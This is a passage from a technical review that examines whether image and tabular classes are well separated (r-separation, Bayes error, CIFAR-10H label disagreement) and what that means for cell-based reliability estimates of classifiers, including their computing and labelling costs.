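The minimum distances fall sharply when pairs from the same class are included, and Yang and colleagues conclude that images of the same class are closer together than images of different classes. That is true of the very closest pairs, many of which are presumably near-duplicates of the kind that Barz and Denzler found, and near-duplicates usually share a label. But the mean distances, which describe the typical image, hardly change outside MNIST. On average, a CIFAR-10 image is 0.479 from the closest image of another class and about 0.476 from the closest image of any class, so including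 its own class reduces the distance by only about 0.003.

On CIFAR-10 the side of a cell has to be below 0.212, which is less than half the typical distance to the nearest neighbour. Nearly every cell that contains an image will therefore contain only one, which is why labels within a cell don't conflict.

With random labels, CIFAR-10 still has a separation of 0.125, which is 4 times the attack radius and well within the range of 3 to 7. An assessor who knew only this ratio would conclude that the classes were comfortably separated, although the labels are meaningless. On CIFAR-10, a separation larger than the attack radius therefore mainly reflects how thinly 50,000 images are spread over a space with 3,072 dimensions. Comparing the separation with the attack radius is a more demanding test on SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, where the separation is below the radius with random labels but not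 with the true ones.

### Counting conflicts instead of finding the closest pair

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) appeared a year before the paper by Yang and colleagues. It measures the separation of image classes by how many mistakes even the best possible classifier must make under attack, so the result doesn't depend on a single pair of images.

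If two images of different classes are no more than 2β apart, an attacker who can move any image by up to β can bring them to the same point, so any classifier gets one of them wrong. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes and matched as many such pairs as they could, using each image at most once. The number of pairs is the smallest possible number of mistakes. A duplicate image with two labels adds one mistake among the 4,000 images, or 0.025%, whereas it would reduce the minimum distance between the classes to zero.

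In ℓ∞ distance they found almost no conflicts. For the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, and for two classes of clothing in Fashion-MNIST, the smallest possible error was zero at nearly every β they tried. It rose to one half at β = 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. For cats and horses in CIFAR-10 the error stayed at zero up to β = 0.2, so the closest cat and horse in the sample were more than 0.4 apart. This is near the upper end of the range that Park and colleagues found between pairs of classes.

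Because the ℓ∞ results showed so little, Bhagoji and colleagues concentrated on straight-line distance. They found that an attacker needs a much larger β to reduce the best classifier to guessing on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and concluded that the CIFAR-10 classes are better separated. The minimum straight-line distances that Park and colleagues measured are also larger for CIFAR-10 (2.830) than for MNIST (2.398). But which dataset is better separated depends on the choice of distance, since the ℓ∞ minimum is larger for MNIST (0.737) than for CIFAR-10 (0.212). Straight-line distance adds up differences over all the pixel values, and a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many of them as an MNIST image.

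Straight-line distance is also a poor guide to content, since two images less than 3.0 apart may be copies of the same picture or may belong to different classes. When researchers removed duplicates from the pool of 80 million images, they found that most of the pairs they examined below that distance were copies. Yet the closest differently labelled images in CIFAR-10 are only 2.830 apart.

### Data in tables

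Images have thousands of coordinates, so two of them can easily differ somewhere. Many classifiers instead work on tables, with one row for each patient or bank customer and perhaps a dozen columns. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, examined 13 such datasets, each with two classes and every column scaled from 0 to 1. They calculated the smallest share of rows they would have to remove to make r at least 0.00001, then measured the separation of the remaining rows.

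| Dataset | Rows | Columns (of which yes/no) | Share to remove | 2r afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compasbin | 6,907 | 12 (12) | 32% | 1.00 |
| ficobin | 10,459 | 17 (17) | 21% | 1.00 |
| mammo | 961 | 14 (13) | 17% | 0.33 |
| adult | 32,561 | 36 (36) | 12% | 1.00 |
| bank | 41,188 | 57 (57) | 3% | 1.00 |
| careval | 1,728 | 15 (15) | none | 1.00 |
| mushroom | 8,124 | 113 (113) | none | 1.00 |
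| ionosphere | 351 | 34 (1) | none | 0.80 |
| heart | 270 | 20 (13) | none | 0.13 |
| breastcancer | 683 | 9 (0) | none | 0.11 |
| diabetes | 768 | 8 (0) | none | 0.11 |
| bank2 | 41,188 | 63 (53) | none | 0.0004 |
| spambase | 4,601 | 57 (0) | none | 0.000063 |

Five of the 13 datasets are not separated, for a different reason than SVHN. The compasbin dataset has 6,907 rows but only 12 yes/no columns, which allow at most 4,096 different rows. Many people therefore have identical entries, and some of them have different outcomes. Both labels can be correct, because the columns don't contain enough information to determine the outcome. No cell is small enough to separate two identical rows, and if a third of the people were removed from the data, such cases would still occur when the classifier is used.

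The ℓ∞ distance between two rows of yes/no answers is either 0 or 1. Once the conflicting duplicates are removed, the separation must be 1, even if the remaining rows differ in only one answer. The values of 1.00 therefore don't show that the classes differ in many answers.

Whether a dataset satisfies r-separation can depend on the choice of columns. The two bank datasets describe the same telephone marketing campaign, but the version with only yes/no columns satisfies r-separation only after 3% of its rows are removed. The other version keeps some columns as numbers, which separates all the conflicting customers, though only by 0.0004. The emails in spambase are separated by even less. Strictly speaking, spambase and the numeric bank dataset both satisfy r-separation, but a grid for spambase would need almost 16,000 divisions along each of its 57 columns.

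Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that separation is approximately correct for these datasets, because 11 of the 13 satisfy it after at most 17% of the rows are removed. That may be good enough for their purpose of finding decision trees that are accurate, robust and easy to understand. But a reliability model often has to estimate failure rates far below 1%, and an assumption that fails for 17% of the inputs, or even for 3%, could easily introduce an error larger than the failure rate itself.

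## Whether a distance measured on a sample holds for future inputs

The reliability model takes its cell size from an existing dataset, but the cells also have to suit future inputs. The distance between the closest differently labelled pair in the dataset is only an upper limit on the minimum distance between classes, because future inputs may form a closer pair.

### Why a sample overstates the separation

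A dataset contains only some of the possible inputs, so the smallest distance measured between differently labelled points is at least the true separation distance, unless a wrong label pushes it lower. Adding data can reduce this measured minimum but never increase it.

In the traffic-light example, red readings go up to 0.40 and green ones start at 0.50, so the true r is 0.05. Suppose the highest red reading in a small sample is 0.37 and the lowest green one is 0.53. The estimated r is then 0.08. An assessor who chose a cell radius of 0.07 would believe it was safe, but a cell from 0.38 to 0.52 contains both colours.

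The synthetic datasets of Zhao and colleagues seem to show this effect. Besides the Siemens toy problem, they made two more sets of points in a square, one relatively sparse and one relatively dense. For each set, the table gives their estimate of r, the grid they used and the error of the classifier they trained.

| Dataset | Estimated r | Grid | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse set | 0.004392 | 250 × 250 | 8.00% |
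| Siemens toy problem | 0.004013 | 250 × 250 | 1.80% |
| Dense set | 0.002001 | 500 × 500 | 0.79% |

Zhao and colleagues call r a "difficulty indicator" and say that a smaller r means a harder classification problem. In their results, however, the dense set has the smallest r and the lowest error, and the sparse set has the largest r and the highest error. They attribute the dense set's small r to its density.

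Density would explain both columns, although three datasets are weak evidence, especially as they also differ in other ways. More points bring the closest pair nearer together and also train a better classifier. The true r may well be related to difficulty, but the estimated r reflects both difficulty and the amount of data, so a large value can simply mean that the dataset is small.

### How fast the closest pair shrinks when there is no gap

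As the sample grows, the measured minimum distance between classes falls towards the width of the gap between them, or towards zero if there is no gap. A short calculation gives the rate, which depends on the number of dimensions.

Suppose two equally common classes overlap, so that both occur throughout some region with $d$ dimensions. Among $n$ independent points there are about $n^2/4$ pairs with different labels. The chance that the two points of a pair lie within a small distance $\delta$ of each other is proportional to the volume of a ball of radius $\delta$, and so to $\delta^d$. The expected number of differently labelled pairs within $\delta$ is therefore proportional to $n^2\delta^d$. The closest pair lies roughly where this number reaches 1, which gives

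$$\delta_{\min} \propto n^{-2/d}.$$

*Extreme values for characteristic radii of a Poisson-Voronoi tessellation* (2013) proves the same rate for the closest pair among unlabeled points scattered uniformly at random.

Classes can also share a boundary without overlapping. One point of a close pair must then lie within $\delta$ of the boundary, which adds a factor of $\delta$ and makes the expected number of close pairs proportional to $n^2\delta^{d+1}$. The minimum distance therefore shrinks slightly more slowly, as $n^{-2/(d+1)}$. Both results assume that the points are independent draws from one distribution, and that inputs of both classes are reasonably common where the classes meet.

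| Dimensions | Overlapping: distance left after 10 times the data | Overlapping: data needed to halve it | Touching: distance left after 10 times the data | Touching: data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 2 times | 22% | 2.8 times |
| 13 | 70% | 91 times | 72% | 128 times |
| 50 | 91% | 34 million times | 91% | 47 million times |

An assessor who collected ten times as much data would notice the gap closing in two dimensions, but nobody could collect enough data to notice it in 50. For photographs, the relevant $d$ is the number of independent ways in which they vary. This is much smaller than the number of pixel values, because neighbouring pixels usually look alike, but certainly larger than two.

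The starting distance can also be large even when the classes overlap completely. Suppose 50,000 points are placed uniformly at random in a cube with sides of length 1, and a coin toss decides the label of each. The ℓ∞ distance within which one would expect to find one pair with different labels is 0.00002 in two dimensions, 0.11 in 13 and 0.30 in 30. The last figure is larger than the 0.212 measured on CIFAR-10. Real photographs aren't spread evenly over a cube, so this example doesn't estimate the distance for CIFAR-10, but it shows that a minimum of 0.212 among 50,000 images is compatible with classes that have no gap between them.

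### How often a new input sets a new minimum

The same kind of reasoning also supplies an argument in favour of the estimate. Take $n+1$ independent draws from one operational profile, all correctly labelled. Their order carries no information, so any of them is equally likely to have come last. The closest differently labelled pair contains two of the $n+1$ points. The chance that the last point belongs to it, and so sets a new minimum, is therefore

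$$\frac{2}{n+1}.$$

If several pairs tie for closest, the chance is smaller. For a dataset of 60,000 images, the chance is at most about 3 in 100,000. This bound holds in any number of dimensions, whether or not there is a gap between the classes.

The bound applies to the labels of normal cells. Suppose the next input is a dog that falls in a cell labelled "cat" because the cell contains a picture of a cat. The side of the cell is smaller than the estimated 2r, so the dog is closer to that cat than any two differently labelled images in the sample were to each other. The chance that the next input sets a new minimum like this is at most $2/(n+1)$. An assessor who overestimates r will therefore rarely see an input that contradicts the label of a normal cell.

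This gives little reassurance for images, though. CIFAR-10 images are so far apart relative to the size of the permitted cells that a new one will nearly always fall in an empty cell, where the bound is uninformative. The figure is also an average over all the datasets the assessor might have drawn, and it can be worse for a particular dataset.

Over a longer period, new minima are almost certain. As a dataset grows from 60,000 to 600,000 inputs, the expected number is

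$$\frac{2}{60{,}001} + \frac{2}{60{,}002} + \dots + \frac{2}{600{,}000} \approx 2\ln 10 \approx 4.6.$$

A tenfold increase in the number of inputs brings no new minimum only if both members of the final closest pair were already among the first tenth of the inputs, which has a probability of 1%. (These figures again ignore ties.) The next tenfold increase, to 6 million, brings another 4.6 new minima on average. If the classes overlap, each new minimum is typically about 39% below the previous one in two dimensions, but only about 7% below it in 13. In high dimensions the estimate therefore keeps falling in small steps, which makes it look much like an estimate that is about to settle.

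The available data are consistent with both cases. Siedel and colleagues found no closer pair when they added the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images to the 50,000 training images. With or without a gap, there was a (5/6)², or 69%, chance that both images in the closest pair among all 60,000 would be in the training set, so this result is little evidence that the minimum has settled.

All of these figures depend on the operational profile staying the same. If a robot moves to murkier water or a website attracts a new kind of user, the new inputs no longer come from the old distribution, and the bound of $2/(n+1)$ no longer applies. Successive camera frames also break the independence assumption. Removing awkward examples, as Yang and colleagues did with SVHN, undermines the bound too.

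### Estimates of how much image classes overlap

Some researchers doubt that there is a gap between image classes. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that taking or compressing a photograph loses information, so some pictures could belong to more than one class. Their example is a picture that looks like a cat but could also be a dog seen from behind.

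The usual measure of such overlap is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve:

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \max_k\, p(k \mid x)\right]$$

Here $p(k \mid x)$ is the probability that input $x$ belongs to class $k$. If a blurred picture shows a cat in 90% of its occurrences and a dog in the other 10%, the best classifier outputs "cat" and is wrong 10% of the time. A problem that satisfies r-separation has a Bayes error of zero. A Bayes error of zero does not imply r-separation, because classes that touch along a sharp border also have a Bayes error of zero, even though their r is zero.

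#### A ceiling on certified accuracy

Zhang and Sun used this idea to calculate an upper limit on certified robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which a verification program can prove that a classifier gives the correct label throughout a ball around the input. For CIFAR-10 and a radius of 2/255, or about 0.008, the limit is 67.49%. The best training methods reached 53.89% in 2017 and 62.84% in 2023.

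Zhang and Sun's ceiling on robust accuracy contradicts the measured separation. If the true r of CIFAR-10 were close to the estimated 0.106, the theorem by Yang and colleagues would guarantee a classifier with 100% robust accuracy at more than 13 times the radius Zhang and Sun used. Such a classifier certainly exists for the images in the dataset, so the ceiling can only be a claim about images outside it, which raises the question of how Zhang and Sun learned about those images.

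One part of their calculation spreads the probability of each input evenly over the ball around it, since a robust classifier has to give the whole ball the label of its centre. Where balls from different classes overlap, the labels mix and the Bayes error rises. They prove that this step can never lower the Bayes error, but they don't assume that it causes an increase. If the classes are r-separated and the balls have a radius below r, balls from different classes don't overlap and the step adds no error.

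The other part does come close to assuming it. To spread the probabilities, Zhang and Sun first estimate the distribution of each class by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each image and adds up the bumps of each class. To cover images outside the dataset, the bumps have to be wide enough to fill the spaces between images of the same class. On CIFAR-10, the nearest image of another class is on average hardly further away than the nearest image of any class, so bumps that wide also reach into the other classes. The method would find overlap there even if the real classes had a gap between them.

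Dong and colleagues use the same technique to estimate operational profiles. They warn that the choice of bump width affects its accuracy most in high dimensions, and they compress images to a few dimensions before applying it.

Using a separate method, Zhang and Sun estimate that the Bayes errors of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are between 3.1% and 5.2%. They also prove that with $K$ classes the unavoidable robust error is at least $K/(K-1)$ times the Bayes error. For ten classes, this gives a minimum robust error of 3.4% to 5.8%, which limits robust accuracy to between 94% and 97%. These results suggest that most of the drop to 67.49% comes from the estimated densities and the spreading, rather than from ambiguous images.

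The theory works well where the overlap is known. Moons is an artificial problem with two crescent-shaped classes, each with a distribution given by a formula. Its Bayes error is 8.54%, so no classifier can exceed 91.46% accuracy, and an ordinary network reached 91.23%. At a radius of 0.15, the ceiling on certified accuracy was 85.72%, and a network trained for robustness reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun note that no training method had exceeded the ceiling, but this is weak evidence that the ceiling is correct, since poor training methods would also fall short of it.

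Overlap also matters much less for a failure rate than for worst-case robustness. Zhang and Sun repeated the Moons test with a stricter rule that also required the classifier to match the labels of the other inputs in each ball. Certified accuracy fell from 84.24% to practically zero, because with enough test points almost every ball contained an input the classifier got wrong. Yet the same classifier was right on 89.66% of ordinary inputs.

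In a follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), Zhang and Sun allowed a small share of each ball to have the wrong output. They proved that overlap then lowers the ceiling less, and that the ceiling rises with the share allowed. The reliability model adds up such shares, so the 67.49% ceiling would not apply to it even if the estimated densities were right.

#### Overlap from added noise

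Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, measured overlap with and without smoothing. Like Bhagoji and colleagues, they matched images from two classes and counted the pairs an attacker could make identical. For classes 3 and 5 of CIFAR-10 (cats and dogs in the usual numbering), the smallest possible error was zero for attacks of up to 40/255 per pixel value, so no cat in the data was within 80/255 (about 0.31) of a dog.

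Pydi and Jog thought it unreasonable to expect perfect robustness against such strong attacks on the true distribution. They therefore repeated the calculation after replacing each image with a bell-shaped cloud of noisy copies, which is also a common way to enlarge a training set, and they tried clouds of different widths. For an attack of size 3, measured in straight-line distance, the smallest possible error was zero for the original images but 25% for the widest clouds.

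This overlap comes from the noise. The standard deviation of the widest clouds was half the average distance between images of the two classes, so two clouds at the average distance are two standard deviations apart. Even the best classifier would mislabel about 16% of the points from such a pair without an attacker. The noise is also far stronger than anything a camera produces. The closest differently labelled images in CIFAR-10 are 2.830 apart in straight-line distance, so half the average distance is more than 1.4. Noise with that standard deviation in every pixel value, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, would make any photograph unrecognisable. The 25% is a correct limit for classifying such noisy copies, but we can learn little from it about classifying photographs.

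*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives limits on robustness from general properties of the class distributions, such as how quickly probability falls off from a class's centre. These limits can apply even where perfect accuracy is possible without an attacker. They need no smoothing, but applying them still requires knowing the shape of the class distributions, which a finite set of images doesn't reveal.

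### What disagreement between people shows

Human labels offer evidence of overlap that doesn't depend on pixel distances. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) reports that the CIFAR-10H dataset has between 47 and 63 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The participants saw the images at the same low resolution as a classifier does, so their labels reflect any information lost in shrinking the photographs.

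Zhang and Sun cite CIFAR-10H as evidence against well-separated image classes, because people disagreed about the labels of more than a third of the images. If a picture really can be either a cat or a dog, it belongs to both classes, so the distance between them is zero and r is zero too.

But one stray answer among 50 is enough to count as disagreement. *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks* (2025) reports that the 2,750 participants were told to answer as quickly as possible, and it treats their deviations from the official label as errors. Even if every picture were perfectly clear, a 1% chance of a slip in each answer could produce disagreement on about 39% of the images ($1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$).

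The amount of disagreement is a better guide. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) treats the votes for each image as a probability distribution over the ten classes. Even a perfect prediction of these distributions has an average loss of 0.147, which is the average uncertainty in the votes. An image would have this much uncertainty if about 97% of people chose one class and 3% another. Most images probably have less, and a few have much more.

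Slips are unlikely to explain all of the disagreement. In the same experiment, a network trained on the full votes predicted the votes for new images considerably better than one trained on a single label per image, although both predicted the most popular class about equally well. This suggests some of the disagreement depends on the content of the image. The five workers who rechecked suspicious labels for Northcutt and colleagues also failed to reach a majority on 32 CIFAR-10 images, which is hard to attribute to haste.

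Estimating the Bayes error from votes requires further assumptions. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* proves that even perfectly calibrated probabilities can give a badly wrong estimate. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the images rated "70% cat" are cats. Suppose half the images are obvious cats and half are obvious dogs, and a rater calls every one "50% cat". These ratings are perfectly calibrated but imply a Bayes error of 50%, when the true value is zero. The paper shows that a standard correction, isotonic calibration, gives the right answer with enough data, provided that the original ratings rank the images correctly.

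Given the votes, a few CIFAR-10 images probably have no single correct label, so strict r-separation probably fails for small photographs. The votes don't support nearly as much overlap as Zhang and Sun's 67.49% ceiling implies.

### Whether rare exceptions matter

Yang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledge that their theorem applies to the full support of the distribution while their measurements cover only particular images, so they can't guarantee a perfect classifier for the whole distribution. They still expect high accuracy and robustness on the test sets because, even if the classes come close to each other somewhere, the close images are rare enough not to appear in those sets. A guarantee for the whole distribution would also require assuming that the data represent its support.

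The test sets can be used to quantify "rare enough". None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is closer to a differently labelled training image than the closest two differently labelled training images are to each other. If a future image had probability $p$ of being that close, the chance of seeing none among 10,000 would be $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.0003. So, with 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 in 10,000 future images will be that close, provided they resemble the test images. This bound is more than tight enough for an argument about accuracies of 50% or 90%, but a reliability assessor who wants to show a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 needs far more data.

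The reply also addresses only the problem of images that are close in pixel values. An ambiguous image can be far from every image in the training set, as nearly all images are, so a dataset can contain images with no clear label and still have a large measured separation.

Recent papers still start from opposite assumptions. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) considers only distributions in which differently labelled inputs are at least some positive distance apart, "to avoid extreme cases". *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* instead gives each image a distribution of labels, which allows the classes to overlap. Assuming some positive distance, however small, is enough for proving theorems, but a reliability assessor needs to know its size.

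### Measuring r again during operation

Zhao and colleagues accept that r is hard to estimate. They suggest re-estimating it as more labelled data arrive, and redrawing the cells when the estimate has changed significantly. Dong and colleagues add that this could continue while the system is in use, as part of a dynamic assurance case, which is a safety argument that engineers update as evidence comes in.

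This is sensible, but it corrects the error late. The estimate starts too high and falls over time, so the cells are largest when the system is new and the assessor knows least about it. The method also requires labels for inputs from real use, and a single wrong label can sharply reduce the estimate. Neither paper says how large a change is significant.

If the classes overlap, the smallest distance between points of different classes keeps shrinking as data are added, so a cell size based on it never stabilizes. The number of cells in a $d$-dimensional grid is proportional to $\delta^{-d}$, where $\delta$ is the side of a cell. If $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to that smallest distance, as $n^{-2/d}$ for $n$ data points, the number of cells grows as $n^2$, whatever the dimension. Ten times as much data would then mean a hundred times as many cells, with a tenth as many data points in each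 on average.

Repeating the measurement could, however, give early warning of a change in the operational profile. If the profile stays the same, a dataset that grows from $n$ to $N$ inputs should produce about $2\ln(N/n)$ new minima, or slightly fewer if there are ties. Growth from 60,000 to 66,000 inputs should produce about 0.2. If it produced three, the assessor would have good reason to suspect that the inputs had changed or some new labels were wrong.

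## What small cells cost

The estimated r may be too high, so a cautious assessor might choose cells much smaller than the estimate allows. Smaller cells require more computing time and more labels.

### How fast the number grows

A grid of cells with side $s$ cuts each axis of a unit cube into $1/s$ parts, rounded up to a whole number. In $d$ dimensions the number of cells is therefore about

$$m \approx \left(\frac{1}{s}\right)^d.$$

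Halving the side multiplies this number by $2^d$, which is 4 in two dimensions and 1,024 in ten.

Zhao and colleagues used cells with a side of 0.004 for the toy problem, which makes a grid of 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. At the 0.04 seconds per cell they report, the whole grid takes 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes. Their estimated r of 0.004013 would also have allowed cells with a side of 0.008, which makes a grid of 125 × 125 = 15,625 cells and takes about 10 minutes.

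The cautious choice of cell size takes only half an hour of computing. The table shows how long the same two cell sizes would take in more dimensions if the time per cell stayed the same.

| Dimensions | Cells with side 0.008 | Time | Cells with side 0.004 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15,625 | 10 minutes | 62,500 | 42 minutes |
| 3 | 2.0 million | 22 hours | 15.6 million | 7 days |
| 4 | 244 million | 113 days | 3.9 billion | 5 years |
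| 5 | 31 billion | 39 years | 977 billion | 1,200 years |

Images have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. For MNIST, Dong and colleagues use a radius of 0.3, so each cell has a side of 0.6. Each of the 784 pixel axes is then divided into two parts, and a full grid would have $2^{784}$ cells, or about $10^{236}$. For CIFAR-10 they use a radius of 0.1, which divides each of the 3,072 axes into five parts. A full grid would then have $5^{3072}$ cells, or about $10^{2147}$.

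Larger cells would not help. Unless a single cell covers the entire input space, a grid of cubes must divide every axis into at least two parts, so MNIST needs at least $2^{784}$ cells. For CIFAR-10, even cells with a side just below the measured separation of 0.212 would divide each axis into five parts.

### Evaluating only the most used cells

Zhao and colleagues propose evaluating the cells in descending order of operational probability until those evaluated cover a chosen share of use, such as 99%. The assessor then gives each remaining cell a failure probability of either 1 or an average from the evaluated cells.

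To apply this to images, the researchers first compressed each image with a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of neural networks: one reduces an image to a short list of numbers, and the other turns such a list back into an approximate image. The lists had 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. They then divided this compressed space into cells and evaluated the most used ones. For each cell, they took many samples and averaged the failure probabilities of small balls of pixel values around the corresponding images.

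| Dataset | Cells evaluated | Seconds per cell | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 170,000 | 0.43 | 20 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 6.74 | 43 hours |

The totals assume that one machine evaluates the cells one after another. They may be too low, because Dong and colleagues report exactly the same times as the earlier paper, but for a single ball. If those times also refer to one ball in the earlier paper, a compressed cell with many balls would take much longer.

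Compression makes the operational profile easier to estimate, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it doesn't reduce the number of pixel cells that need evaluating. A list of 16 numbers produces one image, and all 3,072 pixel values can still vary around it.

Evaluating only some of the cells also limits what the assessor can claim. If the evaluated cells cover 99% of use and the rest get a failure probability of 1, the estimated pmi can never fall below 1%. To support a claim of one error in 100,000 inputs, the evaluated cells would have to cover at least 99.999% of use. Zhao and colleagues give the number of cells they evaluated but not the share of use those cells cover.

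Using an average for the remaining cells avoids this floor but assumes that rare inputs are no harder than common ones. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, cells A and B cover 95% of use and have a use-weighted average failure probability of 0.4%. An assessor who skipped cell C and gave it the same average would estimate a pmi of 0.4%, when the true value is 1.88%. Classifiers often do worst on the kinds of input they saw least in training, so averaging will tend to make the classifier look safer than it is.

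### Sampling balls

Dong and colleagues give up on covering the input space and evaluate only $k$ randomly chosen balls, each around an image from the dataset that has passed through the autoencoder. If $\lambda_i$ is the failure probability in ball $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, their estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{pmi}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}.$$

At the reported times, 1,000 balls take about 7 minutes for MNIST and just under 2 hours for CIFAR-10. The computing time depends on $k$, which the assessor chooses, not on the number of cells in a full grid.

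Adaptive multilevel splitting also saves runs within each ball. Suppose the classifier is wrong on one point in a million. Plain random sampling would need about a million runs to find an error. With splitting, the assessor samples some points, keeps the tenth that come closest to an error, generates more points like them, and repeats. Because each round keeps one point in ten, six rounds reach a probability of one in a million. With 1,000 points per round, that takes about 6,000 runs.

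The main drawback is that the estimate describes only the surroundings of images already in the dataset. A new kind of image, far from all of these, has no ball and does not affect the estimate. Dong and colleagues also assume that the choice of balls is the only important source of uncertainty, so they leave out errors in each ball's weight and failure probability.

Weighting the balls by probability also counts the frequency of each kind of image twice. Each weight $w_i$ is the estimated operational probability of the ball, but the paper assumes that the dataset is a random sample of real use, in which case common kinds of image already appear more often among the balls.

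In the three-cell example, suppose the cells are the same size and the assessor samples balls from real use, so that 80% fall in A, 15% in B and 5% in C. A plain average of the balls' failure probabilities gives the correct 1.88%. Weighting each ball again by its cell's share of use (0.80, 0.15 or 0.05) gives 0.28%, because cell C gets almost no weight. These weights would be right for a dataset that covered every region equally. For a dataset with some other imbalance, the correct weight is an image's frequency in use divided by its frequency in the dataset.

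### Why the total doesn't need a result for every cell

Dong and colleagues calculate that the amount of computation the full method needs is proportional to the number of cells, because they take the same number of samples in every cell to get a reliable result for each one. An assessor who wants only the pmi needs far fewer samples.

Suppose the assessor has a fixed total of $N$ samples and distributes them in proportion to use, so that cell $i$ gets $N\,\mathrm{Op}_i$ of them. The estimated failure probability of that cell then has a variance of $\lambda_i(1-\lambda_i)/(N\,\mathrm{Op}_i)$. The sum multiplies each estimate by $\mathrm{Op}_i$, which multiplies its variance by $\mathrm{Op}_i^2$. If the operational probabilities are known, the variance of the estimated pmi is

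$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i^2\,\frac{\lambda_i(1-\lambda_i)}{N\,\mathrm{Op}_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i(1-\lambda_i) \le \frac{\text{pmi}\,(1-\text{pmi})}{N}.$$

The limit on the right does not contain $m$. With 10,000 samples in the three-cell example, the standard error is 0.12 percentage points, and the limit is 0.14. Dividing each cell into a million smaller ones could not raise the standard error above that limit.

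When there are more cells than samples, most cells get no sample. The assessor can then pick a cell at random according to its operational probability, pick a random point in it, and repeat $N$ times. The variance equals the limit above. This is ordinary accuracy testing on artificial inputs, each labelled according to its cell. It doesn't show which cells are unreliable, so a developer who wants to find and repair weak regions still needs results for individual cells.

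In practice the assessor also has to estimate the operational probabilities. Zhao and colleagues allow for this with a longer formula, in which $\mathbb{V}$ stands for the variance of an estimate:

$$\mathbb{V}[\text{pmi}] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big( \lambda_i^2\,\mathbb{V}[\mathrm{Op}_i] + \mathrm{Op}_i^2\,\mathbb{V}[\lambda_i] + \mathbb{V}[\lambda_i]\,\mathbb{V}[\mathrm{Op}_i] \Big)$$

The middle term is the one calculated above. The formula assumes that the errors in different cells are independent, which Zhao and colleagues admit is hard to justify. Small cells make this even harder to justify. In the toy problem, the researchers estimated the operational profile by placing a bump of width 0.2 on each data point. This width is 50 times the side of a cell, so neighbouring cells get their probabilities from almost the same data points, and their errors go in the same direction.

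If the formula treats these errors as independent, they appear to cancel out. Splitting every cell into four would reduce the first term to about a quarter without any new data. Small cells can therefore make an estimate look more certain than it is. For the toy problem, Zhao and colleagues report a pmi of 0.004891 and an upper confidence bound of 0.004899, only 0.16% higher. Siedel and colleagues count 4,674 data points in the dataset with the same separation distance, and so few points seem unlikely to determine the operational profile that precisely.

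### Running out of labels

Clever sampling can limit the computation, but every sampled point still needs a label, which has to come from its cell. The 4,674 data points can occupy at most 4,674 cells, so at least 92% of the cells are empty on the grid of 62,500 and at least 70% on the grid of 15,625.

Labeling one point in every empty cell would take at least 57,826 new human labels on the finer grid and 10,951 on the coarser one. Collecting more data at random is less efficient because some of the new points land in occupied cells. Even if inputs were equally likely to fall anywhere in the square, an assessor would need about three data points per cell to reduce the share of empty cells to 5%. That is about 187,500 points for the finer grid and 47,000 for the coarser one.

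The share of inputs that fall in empty cells matters more for the pmi than the share of cells that are empty. An assessor can estimate the share of inputs by setting aside one data point at a time and checking whether its cell contains another. If 60% of the data points are alone in their cells, about 60% of new inputs will fall in empty cells. For CIFAR-10 images, this share is close to 100% because the images lie far apart.

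The smaller an empty cell is, the less a vote among the classifier's own outputs can reveal about its errors. Suppose the classifier is wrong throughout a square patch with a side of 0.012, in an area without data points, and one corner of the patch lies on a corner of both grids. On the finer grid, the patch fills nine cells. The classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout each cell, so that answer wins the vote and the method records no errors. On the coarser grid, the patch fills one cell, half of two others and a quarter of a fourth. The method misses the errors in the full cell but counts those in the other three, which make up 56% of the total.

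As cells shrink, a smaller share of them contain a place where the classifier's output changes. The estimated failure probability of the empty region therefore approaches zero, however bad the classifier is there.

The published results may show this effect. If the test set resembles real use, as Zhao and colleagues assume, the test error and the estimated pmi should be about equal. For all three two-dimensional datasets, the pmi is lower than the test error.

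| Dataset | Test error | Estimated pmi | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse set | 8.00% | 0.83% | 9.7 |
| Siemens toy problem | 1.80% | 0.49% | 3.7 |
| Dense set | 0.79% | 0.52% | 1.5 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the robustness of the classifiers, and say the results for the dense set agree better because that set has more data. The vote would also explain the pattern if the sparse set has the most inputs in empty cells. Three datasets with three different classifiers are not enough to be sure, and the wide bumps in the estimated operational profile may contribute too. But a classifier that gets 8% of test inputs wrong is unlikely to have a true pmi of 0.83% on the same kind of input.

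### What small cells make easier

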